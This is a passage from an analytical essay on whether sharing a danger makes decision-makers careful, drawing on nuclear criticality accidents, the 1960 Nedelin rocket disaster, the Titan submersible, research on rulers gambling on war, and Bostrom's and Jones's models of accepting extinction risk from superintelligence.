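After his death, the laboratory stopped assembling critical masses by hand. A memo recommended remote controls and "more liberal use of the inverse-square law". Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so someone standing ten times as far away gets about a hundredth of the dose. Experimenters kept making mistakes. In February 1951, an apparatus for testing large pieces of uranium under water swung two of them too close together during an emergency shutdown. In April 1952, two people independently made the same kind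 of arithmetical error, and nobody had drawn the graph, required by the rules, that would have exposed it.

| Date | Method | Nuclei split (approximate) | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | By hand | $10^{16}$ | 510 rem |
| May 1946 | By hand | $3 \times 10^{15}$ | 2,100 rem |
| February 1951 | Remote control | $10^{17}$ | None |
| April 1952 | Remote control | $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ | None |

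The 1951 reaction was about thirty times as large as the one that killed Slotin. Distance protected people who could still make mistakes by removing their personal exposure. Los Alamos had five accidents of this type with uranium metal between 1951 and 1960, and none of them killed anyone. Operators may have taken more chances once they were safe, as the view that exposure makes people careful would suggest, or they may have done many more experiments. A list of accidents can't distinguish between these explanations because it leaves out the experiments that went well.

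Similar accidents killed other experts after Slotin. On a Friday evening in April 1968, two experienced specialists at a Soviet weapons laboratory in the Urals stayed late to repeat that day's experiment with one change. They had theater tickets for that evening. They had switched off the instrument that would have warned them, left the control room empty and not told the radiation safety officer. They also left half of the reflector too close to the uranium core, and both men died. Investigators blamed overconfidence and haste, and noted that the senior man had ignored the basic rule that every unmeasured system should be assumed critical. In 1997, an expert at another Russian laboratory, working alone and without the proper paperwork, rebuilt an assembly from a successful 1972 experiment. He had miscopied one dimension from the old logbook as 265 millimeters instead of 205, and the mistake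 killed him.

Besides familiarity, fear of blame may lead people to risk their own lives. In December 1968, at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, a burst of radiation injured a worker, who later lost both legs and a hand. Within about two hours, his shift supervisor tricked the radiation officer into leaving, went back in and apparently tried to move or empty the vessel that had caused the accident. He set off a larger burst and died about a month later. He can hardly have thought the vessel was harmless, but he had been using a method the rules forbade to get a tank back under its plutonium limit, and he may have feared being blamed.

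### Baikonur, 24 October 1960

The R-16 was to be the first practical Soviet missile that could reach the United States. Crews had to load the older R-7 with liquid oxygen shortly before launch, but the R-16's propellants could stay in its tanks for days. They were corrosive and poisonous, and they caught fire on contact with each other. Mikhail Yangel designed the missile, and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet rocket forces, chaired the state commission in charge of testing it. The two men hoped to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a successful launch by 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

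A detailed account in English is RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, which draws on eyewitness recollections, the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok and the official inquiry's report. Technicians had trouble with the first rocket from the start of testing at Baikonur in September. They put it on the launch pad on 21 October and fueled it on the 23rd. Everyone who was not needed was then supposed to leave, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. The general in charge of the test range and the officer running the R-16 tests did not feel able to enforce the rule in front of Marshal Nedelin, their superior.

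The crew found fuel leaking at more than 140 drops a minute. The managers judged this acceptable as long as the leak was contained. Then a fault in a control panel sent a command to the wrong part of the rocket, which broke the membranes that kept the first-stage propellant from running down toward the engines. With the membranes broken, the rocket could stay fueled for only two days. The team had no procedure for draining it, and the rocket would not have been fit to fly afterward. The range commander later said that his staff had proposed draining it anyway and that their superiors had refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war. The technicians stopped the countdown and began replacing faulty parts on the fueled rocket.

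The commission members gathered the next day at a viewing point 800 meters from the pad. When the managers announced another thirty-minute delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the rocket to find out what was happening. The Kremlin had called him at least twice that day to ask when it would fly. He sat down on a chair fifteen to twenty meters from the rocket.

The explosion began with a device that switched on the rocket's systems in sequence. After a test, someone had left it in the position it would reach after a launch. A person in the bunker moved it back to zero, and on the way it sent the signal that opened a valve for the second-stage engine. The signal would have done nothing if the rocket had been without power, but the crew had already turned on its batteries. They had also broken the second-stage membranes, so only that valve kept the propellants out of the engine. The engine fired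 about half an hour before the planned launch and burned through the first-stage fuel tank directly below it. About 250 people were near the rocket.

Nobody knows exactly how many died. An official list that the Soviet authorities kept secret until the 1990s has 74 people killed at the pad. Another 16 died of their injuries, and searchers later found two more bodies outside the perimeter, for a total of 92. *Russia marks 50 years since horrific space launch disaster* (Smolchenko, 2010) gives 126. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* reports estimates from 60 to 150, and a claim of 300 by Oleg Penkovsky, who spied for the CIA. The official count is the best documented, but the army compiled the list within days, while it was telling newspapers that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

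The deadline came partly from people who faced no physical danger. If the launch went badly, Khrushchev in Moscow stood to lose a rocket and some prestige, so his impatience was a case of moral hazard. But the anniversary seems to have been Nedelin and Yangel's own target. Once the membranes had broken, the rocket's condition also limited them to two days. Both men were at the pad, and their exposure to the danger did not make either of them give up the date.

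Nedelin may have had a strong reason to take risks if a late missile threatened his career. That could explain why he insisted on launching, but not why he sat in a chair at the pad. He had no task that required him to be there, and he could have pressed for speed from 800 meters away. Unless he sat there to encourage the crew, he probably did not believe that the rocket could explode. The inquiry similarly found that the management as a whole had been overconfident about the safety of a complicated machine and had made decisions without proper analysis. It identified the direct cause as a flaw in the control system that earlier tests had not revealed. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* blames Nedelin personally.

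The marshal's presence also increased the danger to everyone else. His staff followed him from the viewing point to the pad. Evgeniy Ostashev, an officer who worked on a different missile, came to get Nedelin's signature on some paperwork and died there. Junior officers could hardly insist on clearing the area while the commander of the rocket forces was sitting in it. Some of Nedelin's associates later defended his decision as dedication, while other veterans said he distracted the crew. When a leader shares a danger, people usually assume the leader believes it is tolerable, and subordinates have little chance to check whether that belief is right.

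Yangel survived because a general invited him and Andronik Iosifyan, an electrical engineer, to take a cigarette break a few minutes before the explosion. According to Chertok, Iosifyan and a colleague who did not smoke went along hoping to persuade Yangel to postpone the launch again. So at least two of the people at risk were trying to delay the launch, and both survived. Yangel tried to run back into the fire, and Kyiv Polytechnic Institute says he burned his hands. In a widely repeated story, included in the online encyclopedia article *Nedelin catastrophe*, Khrushchev asked him why he was still alive.

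### The Titan submersible, 2023

Stockton Rush ran OceanGate, an American company that took paying passengers to see the wreck of the Titanic. He designed its submersible, the Titan, and piloted it himself. On 18 June 2023, its carbon-fiber hull imploded on the way down, killing him and the other four people aboard.

Few executives have been as exposed to the failure of their own product as Rush, yet *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) describes an official finding that he ignored repeated warnings about the vessel. The U.S. Coast Guard, in *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025), called the deaths preventable and blamed them mainly on how OceanGate designed, certified, maintained and inspected the Titan. Data from the Titan's hull-monitoring system on the 2022 expedition should have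 prompted an investigation, but the company did no preventive maintenance and did not store the vessel properly before the next season.

Surviving those dives may have persuaded Rush that the hull was sound, which would fit the normalization of deviance. American accident investigators also concluded that the company had ignored signs of damage from earlier dives, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025). But Vaughan describes engineers and managers at NASA coming to share a mistaken judgment, whereas people at OceanGate disagreed with Rush and were overruled. The Jerusalem Post reports that David Lochridge, the former director of marine operations, testified that he was fired after raising concerns, and that the Coast Guard documented repeated cases of the company dismissing or threatening employees who questioned safety. Rush set every alert threshold for the monitoring system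 and refused to have an audible alarm.

This suggests a limit on how much exposure can increase caution inside an organization. Rush risked his life just as his passengers did, but he had much more reason than an outsider to believe in his own design. Wanting to survive could have helped him only if he had let other people's evidence change his estimate of the risk. GeekWire reports that the Coast Guard would have referred him to the Justice Department if he had lived, and the prospect of prosecution evidently had not deterred him either.

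### The accidents that did not happen

These cases are a biased sample, because when exposed people prevent an accident by being careful, there is no accident to report. Suppose a thousand crews each do one dangerous job. Nine hundred are careful, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident. The other hundred are careless, and each has a one-in-ten chance. On average, the careful crews will have about one accident in total and the careless crews ten. Someone who read only the accident reports would conclude that more than nine in ten crews were careless, although nine in ten were careful.

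The warnings in these stories have the same problem. Fermi's remark to Slotin is famous because Slotin died within a year. If Fermi gave similar warnings to other physicists who then lived to old age, or who listened and put the spacers back, people have had little reason to record them.

Other evidence from Los Alamos is less damning. The New Yorker mentions about two dozen other deaths there between 1943 and 1946, from causes such as truck accidents, a drowning and a fall from a horse. Four of the dead were janitors who drank wine containing antifreeze. Only Daghlian and Slotin died of radiation. Many more people drove trucks than handled plutonium cores, so the small number of radiation deaths does not show that the physicists were careful, but it does suggest that most of the people working with radioactive material avoided fatal accidents with it.

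An accident in California in December 1960, a few weeks after the one at Baikonur, is a better comparison. An American Titan I missile, unrelated to the submersible, exploded while a crew was lowering it into its silo. The blast left a huge pit, but nobody was injured, because the Air Force restricted who could be near a fueled rocket. The Soviet crews had the same reason to fear an explosion and also had a rule about leaving the pad, but nobody at Baikonur enforced it. A rule that officers enforce against everyone, including marshals, appears to have protected people better than their own fear did.

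The three disasters are therefore good evidence against the claim that anyone who would die in an accident can be trusted to prevent it, but they cannot show that exposure usually changes little. That would require comparing accident rates between exposed and unexposed people doing the same job, much as the draft study compared the votes of legislators with and without draft-age sons. Exposure did matter in that study, although most legislators would have voted the same way without it.

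For a shared catastrophe, however, the least careful group matters more than the average one. Suppose ten groups each work on something that could kill everyone. If nine of them each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the disaster and the tenth has a one-in-ten chance, the overall risk is nearly 11%, almost all of it from the tenth group. Even if exposure made most people careful, one person like Slotin or Rush would be enough to keep the danger high.

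### Learning from accidents that leave survivors

After the early accidents, the people who were still alive changed how they worked. Los Alamos had its experimenters work by remote control. In American and Soviet plants that processed plutonium and uranium, accidental chain reactions fell from about one a year around 1960 to roughly one a decade after the mid-1960s. Managers hired specialists whose only job was to prevent such accidents, and Soviet plants replaced more than 95% of their vessels with ones shaped to make a chain reaction harder to start. Managers accepted the lower production that resulted, which they had been unwilling to do before people died.

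Even people who shared the danger often learned slowly. Hand assembly at Los Alamos continued after Daghlian's death and ended only after a second death with the same core. The inquiry at Baikonur called for further tests, a review of the launch sequence and better safety measures, but it also wanted to repair the pad within fifteen days and resume testing in November. Leonid Brezhnev, who led it, reportedly said that nobody would be punished because the guilty had been punished already. The R-16 did not fly until February 1961, and The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* attributes the delay partly to the deaths of so many people who had worked on it. The Soviet government told the victims' families to say that their relatives had died in a plane crash and kept the truth secret until 1989, so engineers elsewhere could not easily learn from the accident. In 1963, another missile accident killed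 people at Baikonur on the anniversary of the first.

NASA repeated its mistake even though the lessons of Challenger were public. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia struck its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing another seven people. Vaughan served on the board that investigated the accident, and its findings were similar to those on Challenger. At a lunch after the report came out, a woman from NASA told her in tears, "I can't believe we did this again."

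None of this learning would be possible after a catastrophe that killed everyone. The physicists who gave up hand assembly were either not in the room with Slotin or survived the accident, and the engineers who redesigned the R-16's launch procedure had not all been standing at the pad. If the first serious failure would kill everyone, people have to learn from near misses and smaller accidents before it happens. Some people at Los Alamos did, but Wilson dropped his complaint about the broken counter because he had a bomb test to attend, and OceanGate had a season of hull data and did nothing with it.

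## The view that personal danger makes leaders gamble: how rulers lose office

Slotin could have protected himself by putting the spacers back, and Nedelin by staying at the viewing point, but some rulers have no safe option. A president whose generals are planning a coup may die if he keeps the peace, and a war could be his best chance of staying alive. Chiozza and Goemans base a theory of war on this difference in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011). In their theory, leaders who expect a coup or revolution have much to gain from an international conflict and little to lose, while the reverse is true of leaders who expect to leave through an election or at the end of a term.

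The ruler in the earlier example, who values victory at 100, peace at 80 and a ruinous defeat at 0, will go to war only if his chance of losing is at most 20%. Suppose that falling to a coup would be as bad for him as that defeat. If he thinks plotters have a 60% chance of overthrowing him unless he wins a war, peace is worth only 32 to him, and he will fight with up to a 68% chance of losing, even though he dreads defeat as much as before.

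Political scientists had long suspected that leaders in trouble start conflicts abroad, either to distract people from failures at home or to rally them against an enemy, a practice they call diversionary war. Many studies gave mixed results, and in 1987 Patrick James complained that "seldom has so much common sense in theory found so little support in practice". In *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, Chiozza and Goemans (2004) found flaws in this research, including that most studies counted countries instead of leaders, and that almost none allowed for the fact that, while a leader's danger may cause a conflict, the conflict also changes the danger.

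### What happens to leaders after they lose power

Most theories of this kind assumed that leaders only want to stay in office. Goemans (2008) argued in *Which Way Out?* that they also care how they leave. He collected data on 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003, and recorded the worst thing that happened to each within a year of losing power. He stopped at a year so that the record would reflect what leaders did in office, not afterward.

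He counted a departure as regular if it followed the country's rules or conventions, as with retirements, term limits and lost elections. He counted all others as irregular, except those caused by illness or natural death. Almost all the irregular cases were forcible removals by coup, revolt, assassination or invasion. Foreign forces carried out 43 of the 478.

| How the leader left | Leaders whose fate is known | Unpunished | Exile | Prison | Killed |
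|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rules | 1,298 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| By force | 473 | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |

About 8% of the leaders who left office by the rules suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who lost power by force. Only one of the 1,298 regular departures ended in the leader's death, compared with 83 of the 473 forcible removals.

Part of this gap is true by definition, because an assassin both removes a leader and kills him. But among leaders who fell by force and were not killed, 76% went to prison or into exile. Goemans's explanation is that people who seize power want to make sure their predecessor cannot take it back, whereas a prime minister who has lost an election does not threaten the lives of those in the new government.

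### How conflict changes a ruler's danger

Goemans then asked how conflict affects each way of losing power. He estimated the hazard of removal, which is the chance that a leader who is still in office will lose it in the next short period. The model has the form

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots}$$

Here $h_0(t)$ is the underlying hazard for someone who has been in office for time $t$, and each $x$ is a fact about the leader or the country, such as its wealth or whether it has just lost a war. If $x$ is a yes-or-no fact, a "yes" multiplies the hazard by $e^b$. Goemans fitted the model once for regular departures and once for forcible ones. In the fit for forcible departures, such as coups, a leader who lost an election dropped out of the data on that day.

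Starting a conflict cut the hazard of forcible removal by about 65%, and losing a war multiplied it by about eight in the year of the defeat. Losing a crisis (a confrontation short of war) multiplied it by about 2.4. Neither kind of defeat had a clear effect on regular departures. Leaders whose countries were attacked got no protection, which counts against the idea that people rally round any leader who faces a foreign enemy.

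The next table gives the model's predicted chance of forcible removal for a ruler who took power by force in a "mixed regime", a country somewhere between autocracy and democracy. The ruler started and finished each conflict in the first year.

| What the ruler does | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at peace | 15% | 25% | 33% |
| Starts and wins a crisis | 3% | 11% | 19% |
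| Starts and draws a crisis | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| Starts and loses a crisis | 13% | 28% | 37% |
| Starts and wins a war | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| Starts and draws a war | 2% | 9% | 16% |
| Starts and loses a war | 37% | 54% | 62% |

A crisis looks like a good bet for such a ruler. Winning or drawing one cuts his five-year danger by more than a third, while losing one adds about four percentage points. War is riskier. A ruler who cared only about surviving the next five years would gain by starting a war as long as his chance of losing it was no higher than a little over one in three.

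The same calculation gives a similar figure, about 30%, for a prime minister in a parliamentary democracy who had also come to power irregularly. But the danger at peace is only 8%, so even a won war would reduce it by only four or five points, and almost any other drawback of war would outweigh that. The gain from a war is large only for leaders already in serious danger. These figures are rough because the estimated benefits of winning or drawing a war are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

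"Little to lose" is an exaggeration, because losing a war nearly doubles the five-year risk for the ruler in the table. The University of Rochester's *Leaders and Conflict*, which summarizes Goemans's research, reports that leaders who lose wars are more likely to suffer exile, prison or death than leaders who did not fight. It therefore rejects an earlier version of the theory, known as gambling for resurrection, which assumed that a leader who was about to fall anyway could not be punished further.

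A foreign conflict can protect a ruler by getting his rivals out of the capital. In 1978 Uganda's economy was collapsing and Idi Amin was purging his inner circle. Soldiers loyal to his deputy revolted after the deputy had a suspicious car accident. Amin crushed the revolt, and when the survivors fled to Tanzania he sent troops over the border after them. Tanzanian forces later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where there had been no fighting. They concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left the bodies there to look like battle casualties. Amin lost the war that followed the invasion and fled abroad in 1979. Goemans also cites the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falklands as an attempt to prevent a coup.

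The model treats regular and forcible removal as separate processes, which may be wrong. Officers might stage a coup because they expect the president to lose an election to someone they like even less. In an appendix to their book, Chiozza and Goemans report two statistical tests for this problem. They say one of the tests indicated a problem in only "a handful" of cases, but their table lists 25 out of 64. Many of those were in groups such as rich countries and democracies, where coups are so rare that the test has little data to use, and it indicated no problem for leaders as a whole. I would therefore give more weight to the overall results than to the comparisons between types of country.

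### How a ruler's danger changes conflict

Goemans's 2008 figures estimate only the effect of conflict on leaders' removal from office, and he acknowledges that they do not account for leaders choosing their conflicts. If rulers start conflicts mainly when they already feel safe, starting one will appear to protect them even if it has no effect.

Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, had tackled this problem in 2003 with data on leaders between 1919 and 1992. They estimated two equations together:

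$$C = \alpha L + (\text{other causes of conflict})$$
$$L = \beta C + (\text{other causes of losing office})$$

C is a leader's underlying tendency to start a crisis in a given year, and L is the leader's underlying risk of losing office. Neither is directly observable. In the first stage, the researchers predicted both from background facts about the leader and the country. In the second, they put the predicted L into the equation for C, and the predicted C into the equation for L.

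This works only if some factors affect a leader's risk of losing office but not the decision to start a crisis, and others affect the decision but not the risk. Chiozza and Goemans assumed that a leader's age, how long leaders typically last in that country, and the results of earlier conflicts affect only the risk. They assumed that being a major power, the number of borders, and the time since the last crisis affect only the decision. If age changes a leader's risk of losing office and older leaders start fewer crises, the model can then attribute the difference in crises to that risk.

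They found that leaders in more danger of losing office were less likely to start a crisis. The average leader had about a 1% chance of starting one in any year, and leaders at low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start one as leaders at high risk. A greater tendency to start crises also made leaders more likely to lose office. Both results contradict the theory of diversionary war, and the first seems to contradict the book they published eight years later.

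The 2003 paper, however, treated every way of losing office as the same, so a president facing electoral defeat and one facing execution could both have a high L. Since nearly three-quarters of the departures in Goemans's later table followed the rules, L mostly measured the risk of losing office safely. Leaders who face only that risk would lose nothing worse than their job, and a failed war could leave them worse off than that.

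The average for all endangered leaders could hide that some of them gamble. Suppose, hypothetically, that secure leaders start crises in 1.2% of years, leaders facing an election defeat in 0.4%, and leaders facing a coup in 2%. If seventy of every hundred endangered leaders face an election defeat and thirty face a coup, endangered leaders start crises in 0.88% of years on average. Someone who looked only at that average would conclude that danger makes leaders careful, although it made the thirty facing a coup more aggressive.

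Separating the two kinds of removal can therefore reconcile the findings, and the 2008 results give a reason to separate them, since defeat in war affects one and not the other. The 2003 study cannot confirm this explanation because its model assumed that the risk of losing office affected all leaders in the same way, so it could not have detected a group that responded in the opposite way.

The evidence that personal danger makes leaders gamble is also weaker than the evidence on what happens to deposed rulers, because researchers have to guess what leaders expected. A dictator may know about a plot that appears in no data set, or fear one that does not exist. Researchers also assume that some facts, such as a recent defeat or a leader's age, affect the decision to fight only by changing the leader's prospects, and this is open to dispute. A country that has just lost a war might avoid another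 because its army is in ruins, whatever its leader's prospects. The assumption about age is also doubtful, since Horowitz and Stam, with Rose McDermott, reported in 2005 that older leaders are generally more likely to start disputes.

### Concessions, and Germany in the First World War

Rulers can also gamble by refusing to make peace. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) models a leader deciding what to concede to avoid fighting. The leader concedes more when the outcome of the dispute has less effect on his hold on power, and when losing power would be less painful.

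The two conditions reinforce each other. Suppose giving up a province raises a prime minister's chance of losing office by 10 percentage points, and she rates the harm of losing office at 20. Her expected personal loss from the concession is 2. For a dictator, the chance might rise by 30 points and the harm might be 100, so his expected loss would be 30. He may then prefer a war that is worse for his country, and the other side may not be willing to offer enough to change his mind.

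Debs and Goemans say their theory correctly predicts which kinds of non-democratic government get into wars. It would also help to explain why democracies seldom fight each other. Democratic leaders' survival in office depends relatively little on how a war turns out, and they live fairly comfortably afterwards. Churchill and George H. W. Bush, for example, both won wars and then lost elections. Kant thought republics would be peaceful because citizens bear the burdens of war, whereas on this account they are peaceful partly because their leaders have relatively little to fear from losing.

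Goemans had applied similar reasoning to the First World War in *War and Punishment* (2000). We would normally expect a government that learns it is losing to lower its demands, but Germany's leaders did not. In November 1914 the chief of the general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, told the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Germany could not defeat Russia, France and Britain together, yet the war went on for four more years.

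Goemans explains this by the kind of regime Germany had. A harsh dictatorship can survive a modest defeat by crushing anyone who protests. Democratic leaders who accept a modest defeat may lose the next election, but they can return safely to private life. Imperial Germany was in between: it had an elected parliament, but the chancellor answered to the Kaiser, and Prussia, its largest state, gave richer men more weight in state elections. The government was not repressive enough to silence the people it had excluded from power, and its leaders could not expect gentle treatment from them. The leaders feared that a peace without gains to show for the suffering would bring revolution.

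For leaders in that position, a modest defeat and a total one are about equally bad. Holding back means accepting the modest defeat, so R equals D in the break-even formula and the break-even risk is 100%, which means any chance of victory is worth taking. A dictator who could survive a modest defeat and valued it at 70, with victory at 100 and ruin at 0, would stop fighting once the risk of ruin went above 30%.

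Germany's later decisions look like this kind of gamble. In February 1917 it resumed sinking merchant ships without warning, although its leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. In March 1918 it staked its remaining reserves on an offensive in the west. Prince Max of Baden recalled asking Erich Ludendorff, the general then directing the war, what would happen if the offensive failed. Ludendorff replied that Germany would have to perish.

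The case has weaknesses as evidence. Russia had just left the war when Ludendorff attacked, so he may have thought he could win before the Americans arrived in strength. German leaders may also have cared more about the monarchy or their country's standing than about their own safety. And the punishments were milder than the theory suggests they feared. Bethmann Hollweg lost his post in 1917 and retired to his estate. Ludendorff fled to Sweden and was back within months, and the Kaiser lived in the Netherlands until 1941. Goemans says his theory also explains why Russia's leaders fought on, and in that case the punishment was severe, since the Bolsheviks shot the Tsar.

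The later data give some support to his account of mixed regimes. For a mixed-regime ruler who took power by force, starting and losing a war raises the chance of forcible removal within a year from 15% to 37%. In an established autocracy, the chance rises from 9% to 24%.

### Leaders who face prosecution

Dictatorship could explain much of this without any gambling. Countries where rulers fear coups tend to be poor, have powerful armies, and lack voters who can stop a war. Goemans controls for type of government, wealth, growth, trade and population, and repeats the analysis within separate types of regime. He finds that starting conflicts protects autocrats and rulers of mixed regimes but not democratic leaders. These controls cannot cover everything. For example, leaders who seized power by force are more likely to lose it by force, and they may also be unusually fond of risk, as Horowitz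 and Stam suspect of former rebels.

A better test would change the danger rulers face without changing the rulers or their countries. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric studied something close to this, the growth of international criminal law, in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020). For most of the twentieth century, a ruler who had ordered massacres could still retire abroad. Idi Amin died in Saudi Arabia in 2003 without standing trial. In 1998, governments agreed to set up the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London. After that, exile no longer looked safe for rulers responsible for atrocities.

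Krcmaric compared leaders responsible for atrocities with other leaders. Before 1998, both groups fled abroad at similar rates. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have been much less likely to go into exile, while the others still go. Because general changes in world politics should have affected both groups, this comparison is stronger evidence than a contrast between dictators and democrats. It is not conclusive, because the leaders responsible for atrocities may also have lost foreign protectors after the Cold War.

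Charles Taylor's case shows why exile lost its appeal. He gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria. Three years later Nigeria handed him over, and an international court eventually sentenced him to fifty years in prison. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi, who was wanted by the International Criminal Court, stayed in Libya and fought until rebels killed him.

Krcmaric calls this a dilemma because the threat of prosecution has opposite effects at different times. It makes rulers more careful before they have committed atrocities, since committing them would mean giving up a safe retirement. Once they have committed them, it makes them more reckless by giving them a new reason to keep fighting.

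### Danger from rivals and danger from the act itself

The danger to these rulers has a different source from the danger to the people in the accidents at Los Alamos and Baikonur. Slotin could have avoided his by not doing the experiment, but a ruler who fears a coup is in danger before he does anything. The research shows that he may accept a dangerous war to escape that danger, but it does not show that fear of the war itself makes him want one. Fear of defeat should still hold him back, and a ruler with no enemies at home would feel only that restraint.

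The view therefore applies where holding back is dangerous to the person deciding, and is much less relevant to people who can step down safely. A company director whose board dismisses him may lose money, status and the project he cares about most, but he will very rarely go to prison or into exile because of it. If he gambles, he must be doing so for the money, the status or the project.

War also differs from a disaster that kills everyone because a ruler can gamble on a war, lose it and survive. Amin lived for another twenty-four years after losing his. A ruler who started a nuclear war to escape a coup could expect much worse odds of surviving a defeat.

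Where Chiozza and Goemans's theory applies, it implies that making it safer for leaders to hold back can be at least as useful as making disaster worse for them personally, which is what people who want decision-makers to share the danger try to do. For example, a ruler who accepts a bad peace could be given somewhere safe to go. The drawback is that some guilty people escape punishment, and future rulers may have less reason to fear it.

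## Whether a mortal person gains by accepting a large risk of extinction

Rulers who fear a coup are in danger even if nobody builds a dangerous technology, and everyone else now alive can also expect to die, though more slowly. If the technology might also cure disease and aging, a person who cares only about staying alive could have good reason to accept a large risk that it kills them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument surprised many readers because he had done much to persuade others to take extinction seriously. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. A patient with severe heart disease might live a few more months without a bypass. The operation could kill the patient at once, but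 if it succeeds, the patient gains years of better health.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. He sets aside the impersonal perspective, on which it also matters whether future generations exist.

### The 97% limit

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left, because life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. If medicine could permanently hold everyone's risk at that level, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

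Let $x$ be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then gives an average of $(1-x) \times 1400$ more years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if

$$x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

This is the break-even formula with W at 1,400, R at 40 and D at 0, which gives a limit of about 97.1%. At a 90% risk, the person would have a 90% chance of dying at once and a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years, for an average of 140 years. If success added only 20 years, perhaps because aging turned out to be incurable, the limit would be $1 - 40/60$, or about 33%. Bostrom also allows for a better life after success, and if each year were twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

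These limits assume that nothing else could lengthen life much. Suppose ordinary medical research had an even chance of giving people 1,400 years without superintelligence. Holding back would then give them 720 years on average, and the limit would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a longer wait, and thinks it more plausible if advanced AI is decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is.

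### What the extra years are worth

Most of the 1,400 years are centuries away, and many people care less about the distant future than about next year. Economists represent this with a discount rate. At a rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. People may also value each extra decade less when they already expect to live a long time. Bostrom represents this by raising the total to the power 0.74, a typical value from research on how people trade health against length of life.

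Putting his middle values into his formulas gives these limits for a choice between now and never:

| Assumption | Value of holding back | Value of success | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% |
| Also, life after success is twice as good | 18.2 | 65.1 | 72% |
| Also, extra years lose value | 8.6 | 22.0 | 61% |

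Discounting makes the biggest difference, because it reduces the value of 1,400 years to less than twice that of 40. Assuming that life would be twice as good restores much of the lost value, but a study that Bostrom cites for another purpose provides some evidence against that assumption. In the study, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This suggests that they thought their present lives were at least eleven-twelfths as good as healthy ones. For people like them, better health alone would not double the value of a year, although wealth or company might add more.

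The last row also allows for only mild caution. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them. Someone whose preferences follow his power of 0.74 would also refuse, but would accept if the chance of death were below 40%. Many people would surely want far better odds.

Jones considers a planner who adds up everyone's welfare and decides how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual consumption. For an American, it is now worth about six times annual consumption.

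How soon the planner stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With the stronger risk aversion that many economists assume, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would not run the AI at all in either case.

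People would accept a larger risk of extinction if AI also lengthened their lives. The limits of 4.9% and 1.9% mentioned earlier come from a second model, in which the risk comes all at once and AI brings only faster growth. Infinite consumption would raise them only to 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI brings faster growth and also halves the yearly death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5%. In Jones's model, a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first, apart from discounting.

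A wealthy founder of an AI company who would not gamble for more money might therefore accept a large risk for a cure for aging. Both economists' and philosophers' versions of the argument assume that extra decades or centuries of life keep most of their value. Bostrom considers the opposite view, that seventy years or so is enough for a full life, and rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. Someone who thinks seventy years is enough would accept much less risk, especially when young.

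### Waiting for a safer version

A heart patient might do better to wait for a more skillful surgeon, and a developer might be able to make its system safer before launching it. Bostrom therefore lets the decision-maker choose a date. Waiting costs the average person about a one-in-forty chance of dying each year, while safety research removes some fraction of the remaining danger. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), $p_0$ the risk of launching today, and $r$ the rate at which that risk falls. The best time to wait is

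$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

If the result is negative, launching immediately is best. Setting the result to zero gives the largest risk worth taking today, $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$, which is in the second column of this table. The waiting times are Bostrom's own results, and he counts every year of life equally.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Largest risk worth taking today | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if it is now 50% |
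|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

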